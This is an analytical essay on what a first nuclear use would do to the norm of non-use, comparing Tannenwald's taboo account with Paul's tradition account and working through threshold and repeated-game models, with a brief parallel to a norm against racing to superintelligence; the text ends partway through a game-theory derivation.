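# What a first nuclear use would do to restraint: the taboo and tradition accounts, and the parallel with a norm against racing to superintelligence

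## What the taboo and tradition accounts say, and what would count as a breach

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. This record is called non-use, whatever the explanation for it, and few people expected it. *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who predicted in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept the use of nuclear weapons once people had them. By the 1980s, according to her book *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the world had nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, and states had plans and organisations for firing them.

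Scholars disagree about why the record of nuclear non-use has lasted. On the taboo account, it rests in good part on a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is morally abhorrent. On the tradition account, states keep up the practice because breaking it would damage their reputation, set a bad precedent or risk escalation. The disagreement matters most when we ask how one state's use of the bomb would affect everyone else's restraint, which nobody can yet answer. The same question would arise the first time somebody broke a norm against racing to superintelligence, meaning openly pushing to build AI far more capable than humans before rivals do.

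The possibility of a nuclear strike was in the news in late 2026. The United States and Israel had been striking Iran since February, and one possible target, a facility under Pickaxe Mountain, lies perhaps 100 metres down in granite, where even the largest conventional bombs might not destroy it. Cook (2026) reported in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that the commentator Tucker Carlson had claimed at the start of November, without giving evidence, that Washington might be days away from a nuclear strike. Cook called any such strike very unlikely. At the end of the month, President Trump was still threatening the site but also saying that he was giving Iran a chance to negotiate, according to Rai (2026) in *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*.

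### Why fear of retaliation leaves a gap

The usual explanation of non-use is deterrence. A state holds back because it fears that the victim or one of its allies will retaliate with nuclear weapons. This explanation works well where both sides can retaliate in this way. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, says that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but that accidents, wrong information and miscalculation could still start one.

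Deterrence does not explain restraint toward an opponent who cannot strike back. Bunn's list of situations in which leaders might expect to gain from nuclear use begins with an attack on a non-nuclear state that has no nuclear ally. Such situations have come up repeatedly. Tannenwald points out that for about ten years after 1945 the United States had first a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. It later dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs but did not use nuclear weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in open desert, with few civilians nearby. Britain did not use the bomb in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using it.

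She also asks why non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear-armed ones. China attacked US forces in Korea, Argentina invaded the Falklands, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel, apparently without expecting a nuclear response. In *The World After*, a study of what would follow a nuclear use, the former US diplomat Mark Fitzpatrick (2009) gives another reason for their confidence. He argues that none of these attackers threatened an interest vital enough to justify going nuclear. This weakens the case for a taboo somewhat, since low stakes might explain much of the restraint. But he already assumes that nuclear weapons need a special justification, which years of heavy conventional bombing in Vietnam did not need, and that difference still has to be explained.

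Another possibility is that people turned against major war in general, so the occasion for nuclear use seldom arose. The political scientists James Lee Ray and John Mueller have each made similar arguments. Tannenwald takes this explanation seriously for wars between great powers. It is much weaker at explaining why nuclear weapons weren't used in the smaller, lopsided wars just mentioned, because those wars did happen.

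### The taboo account

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. By this she means the belief that using the weapons would be wrong, not the behaviour of leaving them unused. The behaviour can continue even where the belief is weak. In a later essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, she judged the taboo to be weak in Pakistan and at risk in India, although neither country had used a nuclear weapon in the 23 years since their 1998 tests. The belief could also survive a breach, if one state used a nuclear weapon and nearly everyone still thought that it had done wrong.

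On her reading, the belief rests on two older moral principles about war, that combatants should spare non-combatants and should not cause destruction out of all proportion to their aim. Many people came to think that nuclear weapons violate both principles no matter how they are used. An anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and non-nuclear states pushed for this view against years of resistance from the US government, which wanted to keep its freedom to use the bomb. That history is one of her better arguments against the idea that the taboo merely reflects what powerful states wanted.

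Her evidence that leaders felt the taboo comes largely from how they talked. Political and military leaders were already using the word "taboo" in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use. A sceptic can answer that leaders don't always mean what they say, and she acknowledges the worry. In her view, the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation for non-use, but she does not claim that it explains most of it, and she accepts that luck played a part.

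The taboo is also a bright line, meaning a limit so clear that everyone can see whether someone has crossed it. It separates nuclear from conventional weapons, regardless of the size of the explosion. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in the lecture published as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought these "little" weapons ought to escape the stigma, but it continued to apply to them. In Schelling's view, it is simply an established convention that nuclear weapons are different.

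### The tradition account

T.V. Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo, can explain non-use. *Taboo or tradition* (2010) sets out the mechanism. Everyone knows that the effects of a nuclear attack are horrendous, so a state that used the weapon would damage its reputation. Leaders who foresee this deter themselves, even when the enemy has no means of deterring them, and over time this self-deterrence has helped to create a tradition. Paul partly credits the tradition for the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states, and he stresses that governments can alter it if circumstances are pressing enough.

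He objects to the word "taboo" because a real taboo forbids even discussing its violation, whereas nuclear states discuss nuclear use at length in their war plans and have considered it in several crises. Tannenwald answers that prohibitions of this kind are rarely complete at first. She says they work by making exceptions harder to justify, and by the time she wrote, "last resort" was the only exception still widely viewed as legitimate. That seems a fair reply about how norms grow, though in making it she concedes that the nuclear taboo is incomplete.

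Scott Sagan, another political scientist, attributes non-use mainly to prudence. As Tannenwald reports his view, longer-term material factors and worries about setting a precedent matter more than an internalised taboo. Even without moral qualms, a government might decline to use a small nuclear weapon on a weak enemy because it does not want stronger rivals to feel free to do the same later. Tannenwald calls this a strong argument, but says it misses that leaders themselves saw non-use as an obligation and not only a rule of caution. She also remarks in a footnote that precedent is an odd thing for a realist (someone who explains world politics by power and interest) to rely on.

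The taboo and tradition accounts overlap more than their labels suggest. The damage to reputation that Paul describes requires an audience that disapproves of nuclear use. If the audience disapproves because it finds nuclear use abhorrent, then it holds the belief that Tannenwald describes, even if the leader with the weapon does not. Tannenwald allows for this in her Stimson Center essay, where she writes that the taboo can work through a leader's conscience or through fear of the consequences of violating it. A president who holds back because allies would be appalled fits both accounts. The accounts differ more clearly on what follows a violation, since nuclear use would by definition end the record of non-use but the belief that it is abhorrent could survive.

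### What counts as a first use

Military doctrine and the history of non-use give "first use" slightly different meanings. In doctrine, a state makes first use when it uses nuclear weapons before its enemy does in a particular war. India's "no first use" pledge has this sense, and so does Tannenwald's definition of the taboo, so her definition does not prohibit nuclear retaliation for a first use. In the history of non-use, first use means the first time after August 1945 that any state uses a nuclear weapon in war, whatever its yield. A bomb set off by terrorists would not count, although Fitzpatrick thought in 2009 that this was the most plausible way for a nuclear weapon to go off.

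Fitzpatrick gives the most practical guide to which events count. He defines nuclear use as a fission or fusion explosion used as a weapon. This excludes nuclear tests, whether above or below ground. It also excludes a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and a conventional attack on a nuclear plant, even one meant to spread radiation. An accidental nuclear explosion, such as a warhead detonating in its own country's storage bunker, does not count either. But Fitzpatrick would count a warhead launched by accident that struck another country. Tannenwald agrees that a launch caused by a computer error would physically violate the taboo, but she thinks its meaning would depend on how states framed it afterwards.

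A nuclear attack counts as use even if it kills few people. Fitzpatrick counts nuclear bunker busters, and nuclear depth charges against submarines, as unambiguous use even where they kill few civilians. The Pickaxe Mountain scenario would plainly count too. In one version in Cook's report, conventional bombs dig into the mountainside first so that a nuclear bomb can do the most damage underground with, it is hoped, little fallout. That might change how other governments reacted, but the attack would still be a first use.

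A demonstration shot, a nuclear explosion over the sea or empty land meant to frighten an opponent without killing anyone, is hard to classify. Fitzpatrick first calls it a breach of the taboo but later says that one could consider it closer to erosion, while insisting that in an escalating crisis it would be far more than a test. It seems to count as use under the definition in *The Nuclear Taboo*, which covers dropping or launching a nuclear weapon for any purpose other than testing. Even a clear rule against use therefore has ambiguous cases, and a government that wanted to use the bomb without clearly ending the record of non-use would probably consider a demonstration shot.

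A breach is one open violation of a restraint, nuclear or otherwise. It has to be open because people can only react to a violation they know about. A nuclear violation could hardly be kept secret. Tannenwald notes that any violation would be a very public event in the very small society of states.

### Three outcomes that people run together

People who say that a first use would "end the taboo" may mean that more nuclear weapons would be used in the same war, because the victim or its ally retaliated or the attacker struck again. They may mean that other states would later use nuclear weapons in their own wars. Or they may mean that people would stop believing that nuclear use is wrong.

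These outcomes have different causes. Whether a war escalates depends mostly on the countries fighting it, including what weapons they have left and what they fear, and it could escalate severely even if the rest of the world condemned every strike. Later use by other states depends on what they learn from the episode, including whether the first user got what it wanted. The belief could weaken without another nuclear strike if people came to regard some small strikes as acceptable but no government had occasion to launch one.

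The events of 1945 show that the three outcomes can differ, so each has to be assessed separately. The United States used a second bomb three days after the first, but no other state has ever used one. Moral condemnation grew over the following decades. Tannenwald cites polls in which approval of the bombings fell from 86 percent in 1945 to slightly more than half in 1994. These events don't predict what a use today would do, because in 1945 there was no settled norm to break.

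Much commentary mixes the effect on restraint with another effect, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. In Cook's article, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that a US strike on Iran would lower the threshold for others to use nuclear weapons in the following months and years, while Reid Pauly of Brown University says it would give some countries a reason to acquire them. Both forecasts may be right, but a country that builds a nuclear weapon has not used it, and might want it only for deterrence.

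A breach could lead to a cascade or to restoration. In a cascade, one breach makes breaches by others more likely, until the act is normal. Escalation within a single war is therefore not yet a cascade, however many weapons the two sides fire. Restoration is the return of restraint, whether through punishment of the violator, fear of what comes next or renewed condemnation. If restraint returns through fear, states might hold back again but believe less strongly than before that the act is wrong.

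### Why all the evidence is indirect

Non-events are hard to explain, as Tannenwald admits, because several causes can each be enough to produce them. For example, in an October 2026 interview reported in Al-Monitor's *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), President Trump said of the war with Iran, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." He cited only a lack of need, not a moral or reputational reason. That may have been his real reason, or other considerations may have made the option unattractive before the question of need arose. We can't tell which from one remark to a broadcaster. The long record of non-use has much the same problem, since every year of restraint is compatible with a taboo, a tradition, deterrence, or a lack of military usefulness.

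A first use would be much better evidence for deciding between the accounts, but there has been none since the norm took shape. Fitzpatrick finds 1945 only a partial precedent because the United States had a nuclear monopoly, its leaders understood little about radiation, and they had already burned dozens of Japanese cities with conventional bombs. He quotes the political scientist George Quester, who wrote that "we have no experience to go on". Researchers instead have theory, simple models of how violations spread, the history of other broken restraints, survey experiments, scenarios written by experts, war games, and one real crisis, over Ukraine in 2022.

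## Theory: why one nuclear use might end restraint, and why restraint might return

Someone who thinks a taboo explains non-use could expect one nuclear strike to destroy the taboo, or could expect the taboo to survive because nearly everyone would be appalled. The tradition account also allows either outcome, so knowing which account people accept does not tell us what they should predict.

Quester (2005), in *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken*, expects a strike to make further strikes more thinkable, though he believes the world could renew the taboo. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich is more hopeful, holding that breaking a norm does not erode it. He set out this view at a workshop on a hypothetical North Korean attack, whose proceedings Hahn, Scouras and colleagues (2020) published as *Responding to North Korean Nuclear First Use*. On the tradition side, Sagan thinks a violation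 easily disrupts a tradition, according to Tannenwald. One could also argue from Paul's premises that the drawbacks of nuclear use that sustain the tradition would remain the day after a strike, though Paul does not predict this himself.

| Account | After one use | Reason | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Restraint fails | Once one state crosses the bright line, others start to consider what they used to rule out | Quester and Tannenwald, both with reservations |
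| Taboo | Restraint returns | People condemn the strike, and a norm erodes only when people dispute its validity | Sauer, and Tannenwald in part |
| Tradition | Restraint fails | The practice rests on precedent and reciprocity, which the strike destroys | Sagan, as Tannenwald reports him |
| Tradition | Restraint returns | Nuclear use would still damage the user's reputation and risk escalation | An inference from Paul's account |

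### How one strike could make the next thinkable

Quester uses "taboo" to mean something that people reject without weighing its pros and cons. If a six-year-old girl asks whether she can marry her brother, her parents tell her that nobody marries their brother, without discussing whether the two would get along. Quester thinks that the non-use of nuclear weapons may have become a taboo in this sense over the decades, so that people now rarely examine the reasons for it.

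If he is right, a breach would be dangerous because a prohibition of this kind works only while people don't consider whether to break it. After a nuclear strike, every defence ministry would have to consider it, looking at how much damage the bomb did, whether the enemy gave in, and what the attacker suffered as a result. The answers might be discouraging, but governments would now be weighing nuclear use case by case and could no longer dismiss it as something nobody does.

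Tannenwald writes that crossing the bright line would immediately make the world a new one, and she compares this to the feeling after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that there was no way back. She is describing how a nuclear strike would feel, which doesn't establish what states would do next. The line's clarity would also help people who want to restore it, because nobody could deny that the attacker had crossed it.

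Her comparison of the nuclear taboo with the taboo on sexually abusing children gives a better reason for worry. The taboo on child abuse did not weaken in 2002, when scandals in the US Catholic Church revealed many offences over long periods. Offenders can keep such crimes secret, and even after exposure a large community remains to uphold the rule. There are few states, all of them would know about a nuclear strike, and they have few ways to contain its influence. She therefore thinks that even a limited strike could set a precedent and make nuclear use legitimate in some kinds of conflict. Schelling had made the same point about the Korean War in the 1950s.

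But small groups can also watch their members and enforce rules more easily, and Tannenwald counted only eight nuclear powers when she wrote. She sees much truth in this argument but denies that it fully explains the taboo. It isn't clear whether the small number of states would help imitation or enforcement more.

Governments already plan for nuclear use, which is also a problem for the idea that a strike would make it thinkable. Tannenwald's version of the taboo fits this planning better than Quester's, because hers only narrows the range of legitimate uses to "last resort". A first use could widen that range again, and how far would depend on the strike. Other states could treat use by a state on the verge of destruction as the exception they already recognised, but using a small nuclear bomb on a weak enemy's bunker would reopen a kind of use that had seemed closed for decades.

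Quester himself doubts that one violation must lead to many. The Falklands War of 1982 broke a long period without naval battles, and the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 openly challenged the idea that the spread of nuclear weapons was unthinkable. Pessimists could have expected a run of sea battles and a rush of new nuclear states to follow, but neither had happened by the time he wrote. These examples are only mildly reassuring, because few countries had a reason to fight at sea after the Falklands War, and building a nuclear arsenal takes years. A state that already has an arsenal could copy a nuclear strike within days.

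### Breaking a norm and disputing it

Sauer's case for a durable taboo depends on the difference between violating a norm and contesting it. Thieves steal every day without weakening the general belief that theft is wrong, and most of them wouldn't claim that it is right. In Sauer's view, a norm begins to erode only when people dispute its validity, which for the nuclear taboo would mean that other states found a nuclear strike acceptable. He draws on Richard Price's work on the chemical attacks in Syria. Those attacks broke the norm against chemical weapons, but Sauer reads the international reaction as showing that other states did not come to accept them.

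He also argues that deterrence and the taboo are both ways of managing what he calls Atomic Anxiety, the collective fear of mass death in nuclear war. After a North Korean strike this fear would surge around the world and, at least at first, strengthen the taboo. But he says that the fear does not cause the taboo. Ways of managing the fear can also change. Civil defence was once an important one and matters much less now. Frightened people might therefore turn to shelters, missile defences or a nuclear arsenal of their own.

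Sauer's claim about contestation may be true by definition. If a norm is a shared belief that an act is wrong, and contestation means that people come to find the act acceptable, then contestation necessarily erodes the norm. The substantive part of his claim is that a single violation does not by itself change people's minds. That could well be true of a thief who runs from the scene, but a government that used a nuclear weapon could not hide and would have to defend its decision in public.

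The government that used the weapon would probably defend the strike through a form of contestation. Without rejecting the whole norm, it could say that nuclear weapons are abhorrent but that this strike was different, because the country's survival was at stake or because the target lay deep under a mountain with hardly any civilians nearby. Other governments would then have to decide whether to accept the exception.

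Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, give another reason to doubt that violation and contestation are separate. From six illustrative cases, they conclude that actors contest norms through non-compliance when the norms are not embedded in systems of international negotiation. A state with no forum for renegotiating a rule may challenge the rule by breaking it. Non-use is only partly embedded in this sense. A 2017 treaty prohibits nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. A nuclear power that wanted a looser rule would have no obvious forum in which to seek one, so its first use of a nuclear weapon might both violate the norm and challenge it.

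Sauer's distinction is still useful because it directs attention to how other states respond. But we can't use it to predict whether the taboo would survive, since that depends on whether those states accept the attacker's excuse.

Tannenwald's position lies between the two taboo arguments. She writes that one state's violation of a taboo does not necessarily give others permission. If terrorists or a "rogue" state used the bomb, other nations could treat it as an aberration and come away with a deeper revulsion. She calls a deliberate strike by a major power such as the United States a hard case. People would ask whether the country's survival was at stake, whether it had exhausted its other options and how much collateral damage the strike had done. She thinks a strong enough response could reinforce the taboo even then, but that the taboo is more fragile than most and restoring it would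 take extraordinary measures.

Much of the hope in this position depends on who the attacker is. States would find it harder to condemn an ally than an outsider, and the United States could hardly lead the condemnation of its own strike. Quester suggests that if the United States or one of its friends used a nuclear weapon against a military target and killed few civilians, it might be important to reshape the taboo so that such uses became acceptable, while continuing to condemn all others. He means this to save what is left of the taboo, but on Sauer's account it is the kind of contestation that starts erosion.

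Quester also expects the reaction to depend on what came before the strike. A bomb that suddenly ended a terrible conventional war would cause less shock, and the world might even applaud a strike that prevented an attack with weapons of mass destruction on a major city. Because such strikes would be the easiest to defend as exceptions, they might do more lasting damage to the taboo than a strike that everybody found monstrous.

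### Linked norms and dead norms

Some scholars think that related norms would help to sustain the taboo after a nuclear use. Jeffrey Lantis presented this idea at the same workshop, drawing on his work with Carmen Wunderlich. They define a norm cluster as a group of similarly aligned norms at the centre of an international regime. Non-use belongs to a cluster with nonproliferation, disarmament and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and institutions support it through measures such as no-first-use declarations, nuclear-weapon-free zones and procedures that make an unauthorised launch difficult. Lantis thinks that such a cluster is more resilient than any single norm. He argues that it could withstand a North Korean strike, and that the strike might even push its members to strengthen their commitments.

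His evidence comes from two periods in which the norm of non-use came under pressure: the George W. Bush administration's nuclear modernisation during the war on terror, and the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review and confrontation with North Korea. The cluster survived both, which supports the view that linked norms can withstand threats and changes of doctrine. It is much weaker evidence that they could withstand a strike, because nobody used a nuclear weapon in either period.

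Other norms may also depend on non-use. A commentary from the Stimson Center says that everything achieved in nonproliferation, arms control and disarmament rests on it, and warns that a single nuclear use could stop planned reductions in nuclear arsenals. International inspections of civilian reactors might continue much as before, because states have separate reasons to want them, while disarmament talks might collapse. The damage would also depend on who attacked. North Korea already stands largely outside these norms, whereas the recognised nuclear powers have promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If one of them did so, it would break a promise on which the other non-nuclear members also rely.

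Scholars disagree about whether norms die at all. Deitelhoff et al. (2013) observed that scholars had begun to describe norms they once thought stable, such as the prohibition of torture, as eroding, and others as already dead. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, had studied such cases, including the norms against mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. *Why norms rarely die*, a later article, argues that these norms are still alive. In its account, compliance rises and falls, interpretations shift and states create exceptions, but these changes do not mean that a norm has died.

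Part of this dispute is about what to measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that scholars judge a norm's strength by its legal character, compliance with it, agreement about it, or some combination of these, and often reach competing conclusions. After one nuclear strike, compliance would have fallen, the legal texts would be unchanged, and agreement that nuclear use is wrong might have grown. Scholars could then correctly conclude that the norm had weakened, stayed the same or become stronger, depending on which measure they used.

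To predict what states would do, it seems more useful to ask whether the taboo has gained exceptions than whether it has died. Panke and Petersohn's 2016 article distinguishes the abolition of a norm from its limitation, and the nuclear taboo could well be limited. If governments came to accept small nuclear strikes on underground targets, the taboo would still be alive in the sense used in *Why norms rarely die*, but some countries would have good reason to feel less safe. The limited norm would also be harder to defend. As Schelling stressed, everyone can recognise a rule of no nuclear weapons, but a rule that permitted some of them would lead to arguments about yield, depth and fallout every time.

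### What ends when a tradition ends

In her Stimson Center essay, Tannenwald writes that a tradition depends on repeated behaviour, precedent and reciprocity, and that any violation ends it "by definition". She uses "tradition" to mean the observed pattern of non-use, which a strike would end. But this does not show that states would stop holding back. A man who has one drink after twenty years without alcohol loses his record, but whether he drinks again the next day depends on why he had abstained and how much the record itself had helped him.

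The record of non-use probably does restrain states somewhat, because they worry about setting a precedent, as Sagan describes. Once another state has set the precedent, this reason for restraint weakens, but it need not disappear, because other governments would find two strikes harder to dismiss as aberrations than one. Sauer makes this point about a US nuclear reply to North Korea, which he thinks would show that nuclear use was again thinkable even for "civilized nations". The second user might set a more damaging precedent than the first, and a government that cared about precedent would have to take this into account.

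Reciprocity is also a weak basis for predicting a cascade, because its loss could explain escalation in the first war but not, by itself, the spread of nuclear use to other countries. Tannenwald compares Sagan's idea of a tradition with what Ward Thomas calls convention-dependent norms. These last only as long as both sides keep to them, and when one side breaks such a norm, the other generally follows. This describes two enemies in the same war quite well. But if one nuclear state attacked another in a war that didn't involve India or Pakistan, neither of those two would have broken the norm against the other, so reciprocity would give neither a new reason to strike.

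A tradition of non-use can also weaken even if nobody breaks it. In *Taboo or tradition*, Paul warned that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had expanded the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. The new conditions included prevention and pre-emption against "rogue" states and terrorist groups. He thought this was a bad sign for the tradition. If restraint can decline without a breach, it must depend on more than the unbroken record, so some restraint might survive a nuclear use.

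### Whether the costs outlast the first user

The tradition of non-use might survive a first strike because the dangers of using nuclear weapons would remain. The weapons would be as destructive as before, rivals would still have their arsenals, and a government considering a second strike would still risk escalation and its allies' anger. If these dangers explain non-use, they should continue to restrain states.

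Paul's remarks on a breach are more conditional and mostly gloomier. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, Paul (1995) still used the word "taboo", though loosely, for an unwritten norm against nuclear use. He wrote that a violation could undermine the norm if the violator suffered no adverse consequences. A nuclear state might gain in the short term by using nuclear weapons to force a non-nuclear enemy to give up its aims, but in the long run its success would give other nuclear states a strong argument for doing the same in similar situations. Some non-nuclear states might also build nuclear weapons of their own. He thought an explicit ban, backed by a threat of collective punishment, might strengthen the norm.

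So fear of the consequences might not restrain other states if the first user escaped them. One reason is that leaders can still only guess at the damage to their reputation, because no state has suffered it since non-use became an expectation. In Paul's account of the Falklands War, the Argentine junta considered whether Britain might use nuclear weapons and thought it highly unlikely, because Britain would anger the world and because the United States and the Soviet Union would prevent it. Britain never tested this belief. A first use would give leaders a real case to judge from. If the attacker suffered years of isolation, other leaders might conclude that they had been right to hold back, or even that they had underestimated the damage. They would conclude that they had overestimated it if the attacker's trading partners returned within a year.

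Quester likewise puts great weight on whether the attacker profits. If the world rallied to punish the attacker, and it lost the territory it was fighting for, he thinks that experience could renew the taboo. If the world was inclined to acquiesce, more regimes might acquire nuclear weapons and use them. He treats separately an attacker that still has a large arsenal after its strike. Such a state would be dangerous to punish, so a great power would have the best chance of escaping punishment. Even if one did escape, a small nuclear state should not assume that the world would be equally lenient with it.

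The risk of escalation is more durable than the damage to reputation, because it comes from the opponent's weapons and does not depend on anyone else imposing a penalty. The argument that lasting consequences would discourage further nuclear use is therefore fairly strong where both sides have nuclear weapons. It is weakest where a nuclear state faces a non-nuclear one with no nuclear ally, because restraint there depends mostly on reputation.

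### Believable threats and costly ones

Fear of retaliation has two parts that a first use could affect differently. One is cost, meaning how much damage the retaliation would do. The other is credibility, meaning how likely the retaliation seems. In the simplest model, a leader multiplies them:

expected cost of retaliation = probability of retaliation × damage if it comes

Early in the Cold War, the Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation, which would have devastated the Soviet Union. But critics doubted that any president would carry out the threat once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. Later strategists tried to make nuclear threats more believable by planning smaller strikes.

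A first use would probably make some nuclear threats more credible. Few people would doubt the attacker's next threat, and nobody could still claim that modern leaders would never order a nuclear strike. This could prevent some wars, because a non-nuclear state in the position of Egypt before it attacked Israel in 1973, or Argentina before it invaded the Falklands in 1982, would have less reason to expect its opponent to hold back. If fewer such states attacked, there would be fewer occasions for a nuclear response.

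Sauer points to the opposite effect for the victim. If North Korea attacked the United States, the American threat to retaliate would have failed to deter it, and American threats would become less credible. Both effects could occur together, making the attacker's threats more believable and the victim's less so. Sauer doubts that a nuclear reply would restore the victim's credibility, though this is disputed.

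A first nuclear use could raise or lower the number of deaths a leader expects from retaliation if he uses the bomb himself. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, which would kill a million of his people. That gives 50,000 expected deaths. If a small nuclear strike elsewhere then kills few people and leads to a small reply, he might put the chance of retaliation at 20 percent but expect it to kill only 100,000, which lowers expected deaths to 20,000. If the first use instead destroys a city, he might put the chance at 20 percent and still expect retaliation to kill a million, which raises expected deaths to 200,000. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a more credible threat can deter less if people also come to believe that nuclear war can stay small.

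This is a reason to worry about a "clean" first use. A strike that killed few people would be easier to excuse and less likely to be punished, and it could also make retaliation look bearable. Destroying a city would be far worse for the victims, but it might leave other governments more afraid to use nuclear weapons themselves.

Greater fear can also weaken restraint, since a government that expects a nuclear attack may decide to strike first. Even where fear did restrain a state, Thomas Doyle, a political scientist at the same workshop, would not count the taboo as restored. He pointed out that if American nuclear retaliation persuaded North Korea not to use the bomb again, North Korea would be acting to avoid further retaliation, not because it had learned that using the bomb was wrong.

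## Models: when one violation spreads and when it stops

Whether restraint collapses or recovers after a first use depends on things the theoretical arguments leave vague, such as how many governments are almost ready to follow and how harshly other governments would punish the attacker. Simple mathematical models require numbers for these things. Nobody has measured them for nuclear weapons, so all the numbers here are illustrative, but working through them shows which assumptions change the outcome.

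### A threshold model with nine nuclear states

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) asked why one crowd riots while a similar crowd does not. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join the riot before that person will. Joining gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can't arrest everyone, and the threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody joins the person who broke the window.

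Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Suppose each has a threshold, the number of other states that must have used a nuclear weapon before its government would be willing to use one in a war of its own. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, one use eventually makes all nine governments willing. If the state with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, no other government is willing after the first use, and the sequence stops there. This change raises the average threshold only from 4 to about 4.1.

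Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the exact condition for a full cascade. At every level of participation short of everyone, the number of members with thresholds at or below that level must exceed it. When the thresholds run from 0 to 8 and one state has used the bomb, two states have thresholds of 0 or 1, so the process continues. After the change, the only state with a threshold that low is the one that has already acted, so the process stops.

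Average attitudes therefore don't predict a cascade, and can even suggest the wrong outcome. Suppose all nine states have a threshold of 1. They are far readier to use nuclear weapons than the states in either example above, but none will go first, so non-use could last for decades. One reckless or accidental strike would make the other eight willing at once. We can't tell from the record since 1945 whether we live in that world or in one where every threshold is 8.

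Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". He imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals for the full riot and one demented troublemaker for the broken window, although the two crowds were almost identical. Commentators would probably make the same mistake about nuclear weapons. They would say the taboo had been strong all along if nobody copied the first use, and weak if others did.

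We can also calculate how much the result depends on luck. Suppose one state has used a nuclear weapon, and each of the other eight has a threshold drawn at random from 1 to 8. The chance that none of them has a threshold of 1, and so none follows, is (7/8)⁸, or about 34 percent. All eight follow in 9⁷ of the 8⁸ possible combinations, or about 29 percent. In the remaining cases, some follow but not all. Thresholds presumably change as governments do, so the same strike might lead to others in one year and not in another.

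Small errors in behaviour reduce this unpredictability, but mainly in large groups. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. In simulated groups of 100 and 1,000 with fairly low thresholds, these errors kept cascades going where gaps between thresholds would otherwise have stopped them, and nearly every group ended in full participation. Groups of ten remained hard to predict, with a standard deviation in outcomes of 21 percentage points after 100 rounds, compared with 27 without errors. The nine nuclear states are much closer in number to the group of ten, and they are unlikely to go through 100 rounds.

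Granovetter also considered the case where some people have more influence than others. In his example, a man with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 and stays out. If he counts his friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends are rioting, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters in a crowd of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. In the nuclear case, who strikes first could matter in the same way. If the first user is a leading power whose example counts double, the thresholds that stopped the cascade at one state no longer stop it. The two states with a threshold of 2 follow, and then all the rest do. But if other governments dismiss the first user as an outlaw and count its strike as half a precedent, even the thresholds from 0 to 8 produce no cascade. This fits Tannenwald's distinction between a "rogue" attacker and a major power.

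The threshold model captures her argument, and Quester's, that crossing the bright line could lead others to consider what they used to rule out, but it handles recovery badly. In Granovetter's basic version, nobody who has joined can leave, so participation can stop growing but cannot fall. The thresholds also stay fixed, whereas moral revulsion after a strike might raise them. If horror at the first use raised every other government's threshold by one, the cascade through all nine states would stop after the first. The model also assumes that anyone willing to act can do so immediately, which fits rioters better than governments, since a government willing to use a nuclear weapon still needs a war in which to use it.

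### Punishing a violator for ever, or for one round

The threshold model has no penalty for the violator. We can study penalties with a repeated game, in which the same two states face the same choice again and again. In each round, each state either holds back or violates the restraint, and the choices give these payoffs:

| | State B holds back | State B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3 for each | 0 for A, 5 for B |
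| **State A violates** | 5 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each state does better by violating the norm, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual violation. Repeated rounds can change this, because a violator may lose later what it gains now. How much that later loss matters to a state depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 cares a lot about the future, while a dictator who expects to die within a month has one near zero.

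Suppose first that any violation leads both states to violate for ever. A state that always holds back gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that violates gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

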